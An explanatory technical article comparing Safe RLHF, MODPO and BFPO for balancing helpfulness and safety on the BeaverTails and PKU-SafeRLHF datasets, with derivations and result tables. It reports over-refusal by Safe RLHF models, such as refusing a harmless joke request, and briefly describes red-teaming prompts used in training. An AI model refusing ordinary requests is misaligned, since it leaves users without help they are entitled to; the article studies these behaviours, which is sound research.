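# Multi-objective alignment methods compared with Safe RLHF on safety data

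## What does Safe RLHF do, and on what data?

Safe RLHF trains a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping the average harmfulness of its answers under a set limit. A group at Peking University introduced it in 2023 and released the code, the data and a series of models called Beaver. The two goals conflict because a model that answers every question will sometimes help people do serious damage, but refusing every question would make it useless. Safe RLHF balances the goals by adjusting the penalty on harm during training. Other methods, including MODPO (multi-objective direct preference optimization) and BFPO (bi-factorial preference optimization), fix in advance how helpfulness and safety combine. Researchers have trained or tested these methods on the Peking University group's datasets, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, so they can be compared, with some care.

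### How preference training works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a model that already follows instructions. People choose the better of two responses to the same prompt on a stated criterion, such as helpfulness. The two responses and the choice form a preference pair. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such pairs to score any response.

The link between scores and verdicts is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If responses a and b have scores R(a) and R(b), the probability that a person prefers a is

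p(a over b) = exp(R(a)) / [exp(R(a)) + exp(R(b))] = σ(R(a) − R(b)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The reward model trains by minimising −log σ(R(a) − R(b)) over the pairs in which people preferred a. Only the difference between scores enters the loss, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. A reward model therefore has no natural zero. That is fine for ranking answers, but it's a problem for anyone who wants to say "no worse than this".

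In the next step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model only roughly approximates human judgement, so too much optimization against it produces high-scoring text that reads badly. The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, which subtracts β·log(π/π_ref) from the reward for each token. Here π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model, give to that token. A larger β keeps the trained model closer to the reference model.

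Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the reward model and the reinforcement learning. As *Safer-Instruct* (2023) puts it, DPO implicitly optimises the same objective as RLHF. The trick is algebraic. The model that maximises reward minus the KL penalty gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref·exp(R/β). Solving for R shows that the reward equals β·log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and this term cancels when one subtracts the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Putting the result into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss on the language model itself:

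L_DPO = −log σ( β·log[π(a)/π_ref(a)] − β·log[π(b)/π_ref(b)] ),

averaged over preference pairs in which people preferred a. Training then looks like ordinary supervised learning on a fixed set of pairs. MODPO and BFPO both build on DPO.

### The datasets

Ordinary preference data records one judgment per pair of responses, so annotators have to decide for themselves how much harm to accept for extra helpfulness. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) collects separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. Its prompts come mostly from an existing collection of attempts to provoke bad answers, and Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that follows instructions, wrote several responses to each. More than 70 crowdworkers first checked each question and answer together against 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to animal abuse, and marked the pair "safe" only if it posed no risk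 in any of them. They then ranked the responses to each prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, always placing safe responses above unsafe ones in the harmlessness ranking.

The helpfulness and harmlessness rankings can disagree, in which case a single overall ranking could not record both. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. Response A declines and mentions the law, while response B begins a well-organised answer about planning and patience. B ranks higher on helpfulness, which here means only how well the response does what the prompt asks. A ranks higher on harmlessness and is labelled "safe", while B is labelled "unsafe".

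BeaverTails has a version with 30,144 preference pairs and a larger one with 361,903, in which about 55% of the safety labels are "unsafe". The name of a related dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, covers several quite different sets. Recent papers still use a version with about 30,000 pairs. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists 26,874 samples, and *Suan* (2026) trains on about 27,000. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) uses a 10,000-sample version, with Alpaca-7B as the base model.

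*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes the later version of the dataset, which has 19 harm categories instead of 14, three levels of severity, and labels that people and AI produced jointly. The responses come from three generations of Alpaca models, built on Llama 1, 2 and 3. The training split has 73,907 pairs, but *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) gives 83,400 entries. Ji, Hong and colleagues give exactly double that, 166,800, presumably because they count each pair once with separate labels and once with a combined label. So two results "on PKU-SafeRLHF" may rest on rather different data.

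The harmlessness ranking records which of two responses is safer, but not whether either is safe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) ran 43,452 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs through a GPT-4o-mini filter, which judged 82.2% of the preferred responses unsafe. Only 16% of the pairs had a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one. The exact shares depend on the filter and the choice of pairs, but if DPO trains on the ranking alone, it will often raise the probability of a harmful response because the alternative was worse. The separate safe/unsafe labels, which Safe RLHF uses in its cost model, can prevent this.

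### The algorithm, step by step

Safe RLHF trains two scoring networks on the same responses. The reward model R learns from the helpfulness rankings with the loss above. The cost model C learns from the harmlessness rankings, with the direction reversed so that more harmful responses score higher, and its loss has extra terms for the safety labels. For a pair in which h is the more harmful response and g the less harmful one, the loss is

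L_C = −log σ(C(h) − C(g)) − log σ(s(h)·C(h)) − log σ(s(g)·C(g)),

where s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The opening term is plain Bradley–Terry. The other two push the cost of unsafe responses above zero and the cost of safe ones below it. Dai and colleagues read them as further Bradley–Terry comparisons, against an imaginary response that sits exactly on the boundary and has cost zero. An unsafe response should "beat" it and a safe one should lose to it. Nobody ever has to write the imaginary response, because the label already tells which side wins.

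The safety-label terms give the cost model a zero point that separates safe responses from unsafe ones, which a reward model lacks. In the conference version of *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested the cost model without these terms. The sign of the cost then matched the human safety label only 55.4% of the time, compared with 95.62% for the full cost model in the first round. Ranking accuracy also fell, from 74.47% to 69.5%.

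Ideally, training would maximise reward subject to C ≤ 0 for every response to every prompt. Reinforcement learning has no practical way to guarantee that, so Safe RLHF uses averages:

maximise J_R = E[R], subject to J_C = E[C] + d ≤ 0.

The number −d is the limit on average cost. Dai and colleagues set it to 0 in their first round of training and to −3 in the next two. Limiting the average is a weaker constraint than the original one, since very safe answers can offset a few harmful ones. A limit below zero adds some margin.

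To solve the constrained problem, Safe RLHF turns it into a single expression with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as the price of cost:

min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0, of −J_R(θ) + λ·J_C(θ),

where θ stands for the language model's parameters. Training alternates between the two. The model's update at step k is

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − [η/(1 + λₖ)]·∇[L_R(θₖ) − λₖ·L_C(θₖ)] − η·γ·∇L_PTX(θₖ).

Here L_R and L_C are PPO's losses for reward and cost (this L_C is not the loss that trained the cost model). Both carry a minus sign, so lowering L_R − λL_C raises reward and reduces cost. L_PTX is an ordinary language-modelling loss on the Alpaca instruction data, η is the learning rate and γ a fixed weight. The multiplier's update is

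ln λₖ₊₁ = ln λₖ + α·λₖ·J_C(θₖ),

with a moving average of recent costs standing in for J_C. Working with the logarithm keeps λ positive. If λ is 1, α is 0.04 (the value in rounds two and three) and average cost is 2 above the limit, λ rises by about 8% in one step. When average cost is below the limit, λ shrinks and helpfulness counts for more.

The division by 1 + λ makes the weights on reward and cost 1/(1 + λ) and λ/(1 + λ), which always sum to one. At λ = 4, reward has a weight of 0.2 and cost 0.8, so a large λ reduces the weight on reward without enlarging the step. The 2023 preprint puts half of the KL penalty in the reward and half in the cost, so the total after the division is β/2 for any λ. The 2024 version puts the full β in each, which doubles the effective penalty. Both versions list β = 0.1, so anyone reproducing the method has to check which formula the code follows.

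### The 2023 results

Dai and colleagues ran the procedure three times, starting from Alpaca-7B, and called the models Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. In each round, the current model answered a new mix of prompts, crowdworkers labelled the answers, and the team trained new reward and cost models before the reinforcement learning. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the current model by hand (red-teaming) and added the prompts that succeeded to the mix. When they asked for a Python program that uses race to decide whether someone is a good government official, Beaver-v1 wrote it but Beaver-v3 refused.

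Human raters judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the team's evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Human judges and GPT-4 also compared the models' answers head to head, and both rated Beaver-v3 more helpful and less harmful than Alpaca-7B. The team converted these results into Elo ratings, as used in chess. Beaver-v3 led Alpaca-7B in helpfulness by 363.86 points according to the human judges and 244.91 according to GPT-4. It led in harmlessness by 237.98 points according to the human judges and 268.31 according to GPT-4. On the usual Elo scale, these leads correspond to winning about 80% to 89% of comparisons.

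Separate labels also seem to make the annotators' job easier. Crowdworkers agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, against 61.65% when they gave one combined verdict. This advantage looks fragile, because in the larger BeaverTails set, Ji and colleagues report agreement of 62.39% on helpfulness and 60.91% on harmlessness, about the same as for the combined verdict.

The three-round result doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the algorithm, because almost everything changed between rounds. Each round added more than 30,000 newly labelled pairs, with 464 red-team prompts in the second round and 636 in the third. The scoring networks were new, and the cost limit changed after the first round. The reference model became the previous round's Beaver, so the KL penalty no longer kept the model close to Alpaca-7B. The evaluation set also included a tenth of the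 prompts from each red-teaming phase, so it resembles the training data.

Single-round experiments narrow things down a little. In the BeaverTails paper, GPT-4 preferred the Safe RLHF model to Alpaca-7B in 85.57% of comparisons on helpfulness and 82.57% on harmlessness. PPO on combined labels managed 65.07% and 68.64%, but that comparison changes the labels and the algorithm together. A more telling variant kept the adaptive multiplier and replaced the cost model with a set of 14 harm classifiers. Its harmlessness win rate was 64.50% at best, below that of plain PPO. The multiplier evidently needs a good cost signal to work with. (Dai and colleagues also tested Safe RLHF against fixed weights on reward and cost, and reported that it did better.)

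The *PKU-SafeRLHF* paper gives the clearest evidence on the role of data. Ji and colleagues trained three generations of Alpaca in three ways. The table lists win rates over the starting model, first for helpfulness and then for harmlessness.

| Starting model | Safe RLHF, BeaverTails | Ordinary RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF (combined labels) | Safe RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF (separate labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 76.8% / 83.7% | 81.4% / 86.1% | 87.3% / 86.5% |
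| Alpaca2 | 78.7% / 63.8% | 84.3% / 88.6% | 87.4% / 94.0% |
| Alpaca3 | 74.9% / 77.1% | 82.5% / 86.8% | 87.8% / 92.5% |

Switching from ordinary RLHF to Safe RLHF on the PKU-SafeRLHF data adds between 0.4 and 5.9 points. Switching from BeaverTails to PKU-SafeRLHF while using Safe RLHF adds between 2.8 and 30.2 points, and this gain is the larger one in all six comparisons. This may be partly because BeaverTails contains only the original Alpaca's responses, while PKU-SafeRLHF also has responses from the two later generations. Consistent with this, the harmlessness gain from the newer data is smallest for Alpaca1.

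## How does MODPO work, and how does it compare with Safe RLHF?

MODPO trains a language model on a fixed mix of helpfulness and safety, without reinforcement learning. In *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) presented it as a way to reach the same result as multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF) with less compute. People disagree about how much helpfulness to give up for safety, so Zhou and colleagues wanted a range of models to choose from, whereas Safe RLHF produces one model that meets a safety limit.

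MORLHF trains one reward model for helpfulness (H) and one for safety (S, where higher means safer). The developer picks a weight w between 0 and 1, and reinforcement learning then maximises

E[ w·H + (1 − w)·S − β·log(π/π_ref) ].

The last term is the usual KL penalty. Each value of w needs its own training run, and the best resulting models form a Pareto front. Adding the scores in a fixed ratio assumes that people's preferences combine linearly, which Zhou and colleagues concede may not always be true.

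### Deriving the loss

MODPO starts from the same algebra as DPO. The model that maximises the expression above satisfies

w·H + (1 − w)·S = β·log(π/π_ref) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

Applying DPO directly would take preference pairs labelled according to the weighted sum, and nobody has those. There are pairs labelled for helpfulness, though, so MODPO solves for H:

H = (1/w)·[ β·log(π/π_ref) − (1 − w)·S ] + a prompt-only term.

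Suppose people found response a more helpful than response b. Putting this H into the Bradley–Terry formula cancels the prompt-only term and gives

L_MODPO = −log σ( (1/w)·[ β·D − (1 − w)·M ] ),

where D = log[π(a)/π_ref(a)] − log[π(b)/π_ref(b)] and M = S(a) − S(b).

D measures how far training has shifted the model towards a and away from b. M is the safety margin. If a is also the safer response, M is positive, and the model has to favour a more strongly to reach the same loss. If a is less safe, M is negative and the loss is already low, so training pushes the model less towards a. The factor 1/w converts the weighted score back to the helpfulness scale, because the labels are about helpfulness.

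Training has two stages. The developer first trains S on harmlessness pairs and freezes it, then trains the language model on helpfulness pairs with the new loss, once for each w, using the same S each time. The code is two lines longer than DPO's. At w = 1 the margin disappears and the loss is plain DPO on helpfulness. At w = 0 the formula would divide by zero, but no second stage is needed, because Zhou and colleagues build S by training a language model on the harmlessness pairs with DPO, and that model is already the w = 0 end of the front.

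MODPO's safety model, S, learns only from the harmlessness ranking, and the loss uses only differences between its scores. So MODPO doesn't use the safe/unsafe labels that give Safe RLHF's cost model its zero point. With MODPO, a developer can put more weight on safety but can't require the average cost to stay below a set limit.

In theory, MODPO has the same optimum as MORLHF. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for any fixed function g, every reward function equals β·log(π/π_ref) − g for some model π, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. Subtracting the safety score therefore doesn't rule out any possible H. If training recovers the true H, π is the model that maximises the weighted sum at the same w and β. This equivalence requires an accurate S, annotators who behave as Bradley–Terry describes, and enough pairs to determine H. With finite data, the two methods can produce different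 models because MODPO learns from a fixed set of responses, while MORLHF learns from responses it samples during training.

### A worked example

Suppose β = 0.1, w = 0.5, and response a is 1 point better than b on helpfulness but 2 points worse on safety. The weighted difference is 0.5·1 + 0.5·(−2) = −0.5, and dividing by β gives a target of D = −5. The odds of writing a rather than b should fall to e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%, of their value in the reference model. As a check, the expression inside σ becomes 2·[0.1·(−5) − 0.5·(−2)] = 1, which is a's true lead in helpfulness. Training therefore makes the unsafe response less likely relative to b, even though most annotators would label it more helpful.

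This depends on having many labels, because the loss for a single pair always pushes the labelled winner up. At the start, D is 0 and the expression inside σ is 2, which corresponds to 88% of annotators preferring a. If a's true lead is 1 point, only 73% do. The other 27% of labels favour b and produce much larger updates, so on balance a goes down. A dataset usually has one label per pair, so the opposing labels must come from similar pairs. Without such pairs, MODPO still raises the unsafe response, initially with updates about half as large as plain DPO's.

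The example also assumes that one point of safety is worth as much as one point of helpfulness. If S gave scores twice as large, w = 0.5 would count safety twice as heavily. Two experiments with "equal weights" may therefore trade off safety and helpfulness differently.

### The 2023 experiments

Zhou and colleagues used 10,000 preference pairs from BeaverTails and started from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B. They trained at six weights (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1) and compared MODPO with four baselines:

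- MORLHF, as above.
- DPO soups, which trains one model on helpfulness pairs and one on harmlessness pairs, then averages their parameters in the ratio set by w.
- DPO loss weighting, which trains one model on both sets of pairs and adds the two DPO losses in that ratio.
- Best-of-n, which samples up to 128 responses and returns the one with the highest weighted score.

The main experiment used simulated labels. The Peking University group had released a reward model R and a cost model C trained on all of BeaverTails. Zhou and colleagues treated R as the true helpfulness score and −C as the true safety score, relabelled the 10,000 pairs with these scores, and used the same R and C to evaluate the trained models. This tests optimization fairly, since the scorer is correct by definition, but it provides little evidence of how people would judge the answers.

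MODPO's front was at least as good as MORLHF's at both β = 0.1 and β = 0.5. MODPO generally did better on helpfulness, and MORLHF was slightly better on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues suggest that refusing is an easy way to be harmless, so reinforcement learning finds it easily. At β = 0.1, the two methods moved about equally far from the reference model for a given gain. At β = 0.5, MODPO's lead was larger, but it also moved somewhat further. MODPO beat DPO soups and DPO loss weighting at both settings. The plots may make every method look a little better than it is, because the team tested each model every tenth of an epoch and left out results that were not on any front.

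With the original human labels and β = 0.1, the team compared the trained models' responses with the starting model's, using GPT-4 to judge harmlessness and GPT-3.5 to judge helpfulness. MODPO again had the better Pareto front, and it took 4.0 GPU hours per model, compared with 13.8 for MORLHF.

The 2023 MODPO experiments did not include Safe RLHF, which adjusts its Lagrange multiplier during training, as a baseline. They compared MODPO with MORLHF runs that kept the weight fixed throughout. The results therefore show that MODPO can match reinforcement learning on a weighted sum of objectives, but they do not show how it compares with a method that enforces a constraint.

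### MODPO against Safe RLHF

Two years later, *MidPO* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) compared MODPO and Safe RLHF directly, using versions of both built on Alpaca-7B as its main baselines. MidPO's own method trains separate safety and helpfulness modules and a router that sets how much each contributes to an answer.

The three test sets were Do-Not-Answer (939 questions), PKU-SafeRLHF (8,211) and the harmful prompts from WildGuardMix. The released Beaver reward and cost models scored every response. GPT-4o did too, except on PKU-SafeRLHF, where it judged a random 500. The table gives the share of responses that scored higher than Alpaca-7B's answer to the same prompt. Ties count as losses under the paper's definition.

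| Test set and scorer | Safety: MODPO | Safety: Safe RLHF | Helpfulness: MODPO | Helpfulness: Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do-Not-Answer, GPT-4o | 68.22% | 76.04% | 56.79% | 51.55% |
| Do-Not-Answer, Beaver models | 65.74% | 85.00% | 55.64% | 52.66% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, GPT-4o | 61.00% | 79.60% | 54.60% | 59.60% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Beaver models | 72.33% | 88.54% | 49.72% | 43.46% |
| WildGuardMix, GPT-4o | 43.10% | 67.55% | 43.20% | 52.67% |
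| WildGuardMix, Beaver models | 64.73% | 78.26% | 51.69% | 48.07% |
| Average | 62.52% | 79.17% | 51.94% | 51.34% |

Safe RLHF is safer than MODPO in all six comparisons, by nearly 17 points on average, and the two are about equally helpful. Safe RLHF is also safer on every test set when judged by GPT-4o. This provides a check on the Beaver cost model, which might favour Safe RLHF because the same group developed both using similar data.

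Qi and colleagues conclude from the results that Safe RLHF refuses too much and MODPO answers harmful requests. The evidence for the claim about MODPO is fairly good. On WildGuardMix, where a positive cost means unsafe, MODPO's responses had an average cost of about 1.8. This was safer than Alpaca-7B's 3.3 but less safe than Safe RLHF's −1.1.

The evidence for over-refusal is mostly anecdotal. When a user asked how to make his wife "explode with laughter", the Safe RLHF model told him that he couldn't. Another user asked how to prove that they were not at fault for a coworker's death. MODPO suggested a lawyer, while Safe RLHF said that it was impossible to prove. Qi and colleagues don't measure how common such bad answers are. Two of the test sets consist of requests that a model should generally decline, and the paper gives no separate helpfulness scores for the harmless questions in PKU-SafeRLHF.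 It cites XSTest and OR-Bench, two benchmarks for over-refusal, but reports no results on either. In another example, both models explained how to guilt-trip someone into complying with a policy, and the cost model rated Safe RLHF's answer more harmful.

The scorers also disagree about helpfulness, which the averages don't show. The Beaver reward model scores MODPO higher on all three test sets, but GPT-4o rates Safe RLHF higher on two. GPT-4 also rates Safe RLHF higher on PKU-SafeRLHF, by 4.0 points, as does DeepSeek-V3 on WildGuardMix, by 7.7 points. One possible reason is that GPT-4 tends to rate a safer model as more helpful on sensitive questions like those in PKU-SafeRLHF. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) gives this explanation for its finding that GPT-4's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings on those prompts rose and fell together. If so, high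 helpfulness ratings from these LLM judges don't rule out over-refusal on ordinary requests.

The human evaluation does not settle this because its figures are hard to trust. Eight people judged responses to 100 PKU-SafeRLHF questions. All six win rates are within a tenth of a point of DeepSeek-V3's win rates on WildGuardMix, a different test set. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so I would not count the two as separate evidence.

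The larger problem is the Safe RLHF model used in the comparison. Qi and colleagues say in an appendix that they could not reproduce the method because it needs too much computing power and its data is not fully open. They instead used "their open-sourced model", which must mean one of the released Beaver models, but they don't say which version. The version matters because Beaver-v3 had three rounds of training and Beaver-v1 only one. The MODPO model had a single run on the PKU-SafeRLHF training set, and that run updated only small add-on matrices (a technique called LoRA). Some of the 17-point gap may therefore come from differences in the data or the amount of training.

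Qi and colleagues also trained MODPO at only one weight, 0.5. Putting more weight on safety probably wouldn't have closed the gap on its own with this data and training setup. Their plain DPO results are a rough guide, since DPO on safety pairs alone is close to the w = 0 end of MODPO's front. That model averaged 76.70% on safety and 41.47% on helpfulness, below Safe RLHF on both.

### Reruns from 2026

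Newer experiments test MODPO on stronger models but don't include Safe RLHF as a baseline. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama-3 model on 10,000 safety examples from PKU-SafeRLHF and helpfulness data from UltraFeedback. MODPO gave harmless answers to 69.42% of the harmful test prompts and had a helpfulness win rate of 75.03%. DPO soups scored 60.38% and 67.32%, so MODPO still outperforms soups on a newer model. But MO-ODPO, a variant of DPO that generates new responses during training, reached 95.00% on harmlessness and 69.06% on helpfulness, so MODPO again looks helpful but not especially safe.

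Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, argue that DPO loss weighting, which adds the two goals' losses, can miss an update that would improve both goals. Their method, RACO, adjusts the update when the goals conflict. They compared the two methods on BeaverTails, using four Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models at three weight settings each. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, RACO won 10 of the 12 comparisons, and its win rates across all 12 ranged from 47.59% to 70.48%. MODPO uses one safety reward model for all weight settings, so they are mistaken in objecting that it needs a separate one for each.

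MODPO needs a separate language model for each weight. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) reused the original setup, with Alpaca-7B, 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs and β = 0.1, to test whether this can be avoided. They tried using the trained model with the nearest weight, and merging the two nearest models. Both helped, but neither consistently matched a model trained directly at the desired weight. They ran each setting only once, so small differences could be noise.

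Fixed-weight reinforcement learning has also improved since the 2023 comparison. Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, trained models of up to 27 billion parameters on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts and scored them with the Beaver reward and cost models. Their method, LambdaMix, rescales the helpfulness and safety scores before weighting them, which reduces the mismatch in units. It trains two sets of add-on parameters together and mixes them according to the weight the user requests. With a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model at equal weights, LambdaMix scored 5.586 on helpfulness and 8.487 on harmlessness, against 5.040 and 7.747 for a model trained only at that weight. Training a separate model for every weight, as MORLHF and MODPO both do, takes more compute and may be unnecessary, although Karouzos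 and Aletras did not test MODPO.

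## How does BFPO work, and how does it compare with Safe RLHF?

Like MODPO, BFPO trains a language model directly on preference pairs, but it uses a safe/unsafe label on each response instead of a reward model for safety. *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Torr and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) combines the two labels and the helpfulness ranking into one number per pair, and training moves the model towards that number.

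### From IPO to BFPO

BFPO builds on identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed because DPO can overfit. With one label per pair, the winner appears to win every time. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses widens, and training keeps pushing them apart. IPO gives the gap a fixed target. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, writes the loss for preferred response a and rejected response b as

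L_IPO = (β·D − 1/2)²,

where D is the same log-ratio difference as in MODPO's loss. The loss is lowest at D = 1/(2β) and rises again beyond it. *Suan* describes this as a way to stop the reward margin from growing without bound.

BFPO keeps the square and replaces the constant 1/2 with a label t that depends on safety. Response a is now always the more helpful one, even if it is harmful:

L_BFPO = (D − t/τ)², with t = (3/2)·I(a) − (1/2)·I(b) − α.

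I is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, τ is the strength of the KL penalty, and α shifts all the labels by the same amount. Zhang and colleagues use α = 0.5 and τ = 0.01, which gives these targets:

| More helpful response (a) | Less helpful response (b) | Label t | Target for D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 1 | 100 |
| Safe | Safe | 0.5 | 50 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −0.5 | −50 |
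| Unsafe | Safe | −1 | −100 |

A negative target makes the more helpful response less likely relative to the other one. When both responses are safe, BFPO's target is the same as IPO's, so the two methods differ only on pairs with at least one unsafe response.

BFPO's most debatable choice is to favour the less helpful of two unsafe responses, on the grounds that a detailed harmful answer is worse than a useless one. That is often true, but the less helpful response isn't always the less harmful one. The loss also controls only the relative likelihood of the two responses, so training can reach the target by making the less helpful one more likely, even though it is also unsafe.

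### A product instead of a sum

Zhang and colleagues prove that BFPO's loss has the same optimum as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty on the reward

G = (p_safe + E_s)·(p_help + 1/2).

Here p_safe is the probability that people would judge the response safe, p_help is the probability that they would find it more helpful than another of the model's responses, and E_s is the average safety of the model's responses to that prompt. The proof expands the squared losses for G and for the labels, and shows that the parts that depend on the model are equal when averaged over responses and annotators. A yes/no label can therefore replace the unknown probabilities.

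The theorem covers α = 0. With the shift, the safety factor becomes p_safe + E_s − 2α, which can be negative for an unsafe response. Suppose that 60% of the responses to a prompt are safe. At α = 0.5, the safety factor is 0.6 for a safe response and −0.4 for an unsafe one, so raising p_help from 0.4 to 0.8 increases the safe response's reward from 0.54 to 0.78 but lowers the unsafe response's from −0.36 to −0.52. At α = 0, both factors are positive, so being more helpful would raise the unsafe response's reward too.

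In a weighted sum, extra helpfulness counts the same whether or not the response is safe, and enough of it can outweigh any harm. Safe RLHF also uses a sum at each step, but it adjusts λ to meet its cost limit. BFPO has no such limit or adjustment, so a developer who picks α finds out how safe the model is only after training. BFPO's labels are also binary, so it treats a mildly unsafe answer the same as a very dangerous one, whereas Safe RLHF's cost model can give them different scores.

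The theorem also assumes that the model being trained writes the responses. In practice BFPO uses a fixed dataset, so the average safety in the formula reflects the dataset and doesn't rise as the model gets safer.

### Four responses, worked through

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the ranking with four responses to one prompt. From most to least helpful, they are y1, y2, y3 and y4, and only y1 and y3 are safe. The desired ranking is y1, y3, y4, y2, which puts the more helpful of the two harmful responses last.

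At α = 0.5 and τ = 1, the six pairs have these targets: 1 for y1 over y2, 0.5 for y1 over y3, 1 for y1 over y4, −1 for y2 over y3, −0.5 for y2 over y4, and 1 for y3 over y4. No set of probabilities meets all six exactly. If the reference model gives each response 25% and every pair is equally common, the least-squares fit is about 41% for y1, 32% for y3, 15% for y4 and 12% for y2, which is the desired order. At α = 0, y2 would rank above y4.

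In the paper's simulations, BFPO recovered this order, while DPO and IPO ranked the responses by helpfulness alone because Zhang and colleagues gave them only the helpfulness labels. DPO would also rank y2 last if the pairs were relabelled to match the desired order. The example therefore shows the value of the safety labels more than that of the squared loss.

### The main experiment

Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned Mistral-7B on ordinary conversations and PKU-SafeRLHF examples. They then ran BFPO on 30,000 helpfulness items from UltraFeedback and 30,000 items from PKU-SafeRLHF, updating only some of the model's layers. They treated every UltraFeedback response as safe, so on that half of the data BFPO is the same as IPO. Each training step used equal numbers of items from the two datasets.

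AlpacaEval 2.0 measures helpfulness as a length-corrected win rate on general instructions. The safety score averages two kinds of test. Discriminative tests check whether a model recognises bias, toxicity or unethical conduct, mostly through multiple-choice questions. Generative tests use prompts meant to elicit harmful text, and a classifier counts the harmless responses.

| Training | AlpacaEval | Discriminative | Generative | Average safety |
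|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness data only | 10.99 | 59.05 | 62.94 | 60.99 |
| DPO, safety data only | 4.34 | 56.42 | 96.91 | 76.66 |
| DPO, both | 14.71 | 58.35 | 39.71 | 49.03 |
| IPO, both | 13.15 | 58.41 | 89.76 | 74.09 |
| Weighted rewards (MORLHF) | 10.83 | 58.54 | 64.88 | 61.71 |
| BFPO | 13.33 | 59.09 | 95.24 | 77.16 |

BFPO has the best average safety and loses little helpfulness. It beats DPO by 55.5 points on the generative tests, but IPO also beats DPO on them by 50 points. Compared with IPO, BFPO scores 5.5 points higher on the generative tests, 3.1 points higher on average safety and only slightly higher on AlpacaEval. The paper gives no error bars for these results.

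The weighted-reward baseline is weak evidence about reward weighting in general. Zhang and colleagues took both its helpfulness and its safety scores from ArmoRM, a public reward model not trained on this model's responses. They suspect that the scores for different responses were too close together for reinforcement learning to distinguish good responses from bad ones, and they conclude that the method needs a reward model trained for the purpose. Safe RLHF and the MORLHF runs in the MODPO paper both used one.

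The baseline's scores on three of the four generative tests (21.15, 82.13 and 69.16) are identical to those of a later run that used different data and supposedly a different starting model. A copying error, or both rows reporting the same model, seems more likely than coincidence.

### Ablations and a run with 1,500 prompts

The shift α controls the trade-off between helpfulness and safety. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the generative safety score from 87.39 to 96.66 and lowered the AlpacaEval score from 13.61 to 7.21. Most of the loss in helpfulness occurred above 0.5. Average safety peaked at 0.5 because the discriminative scores fell at higher values of α.

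Part of BFPO's lead over IPO comes from sampling the two datasets equally. With α = 0 and random sampling, BFPO's average safety was 74.45, almost the same as IPO's 74.09, although BFPO's AlpacaEval score was higher at 15.59. Equal sampling raised safety to 75.98, and the shift raised it to 77.16. Zhang and colleagues didn't try equal sampling with IPO. When both methods used LoRA, BFPO still led by about 3.5 points on safety, but AlpacaEval fell to 7.77 for BFPO and 6.14 for IPO.

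The exact label sizes seem to matter less for safety. Four spacings with the same signs gave average safety between 76.94 and 77.70, while AlpacaEval ranged from 9.00 to 13.33. Raising the KL penalty strength τ from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered AlpacaEval to 6.40 and average safety to 68.44, presumably because the targets shrank tenfold and the model stayed near its starting point.

In another experiment, the team used BFPO to improve the safety of Zephyr-7b-beta, a version of Mistral-7B already trained with DPO for helpfulness. Zephyr answered 9,000 harmful prompts twice each, a classifier flagged the harmful responses, and a ranking model judged helpfulness. About 1,500 prompts remained after filtering. Ten minutes of BFPO training on four GPUs raised average safety from 60.99 to 73.90, compared with 66.83 for DPO and 66.07 for IPO, and raised the AlpacaEval score from 10.99 to 14.41. The classifier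 that labelled the training data also scored the generative tests, so the safety gains may be somewhat inflated for all three methods.

### BFPO against Beaver

Zhang and colleagues also compare their BFPO model with Beaver-v3, which was trained with three rounds of Safe RLHF. Beaver-v3 scored 1.00 on AlpacaEval, compared with 13.33 for BFPO, and its average safety score was 71.80, compared with 77.16 for BFPO. They tested the released Beaver-v3 model and did not run Safe RLHF training themselves.

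Most of the 12.3-point helpfulness gap between Beaver and BFPO comes from the base model and training data rather than from BFPO itself. Beaver started from Alpaca-7B, an older and weaker model, and had no UltraFeedback data. Zephyr, which shares BFPO's Mistral base and had no safety training in this comparison, scored 10.99, 10 points above Beaver.

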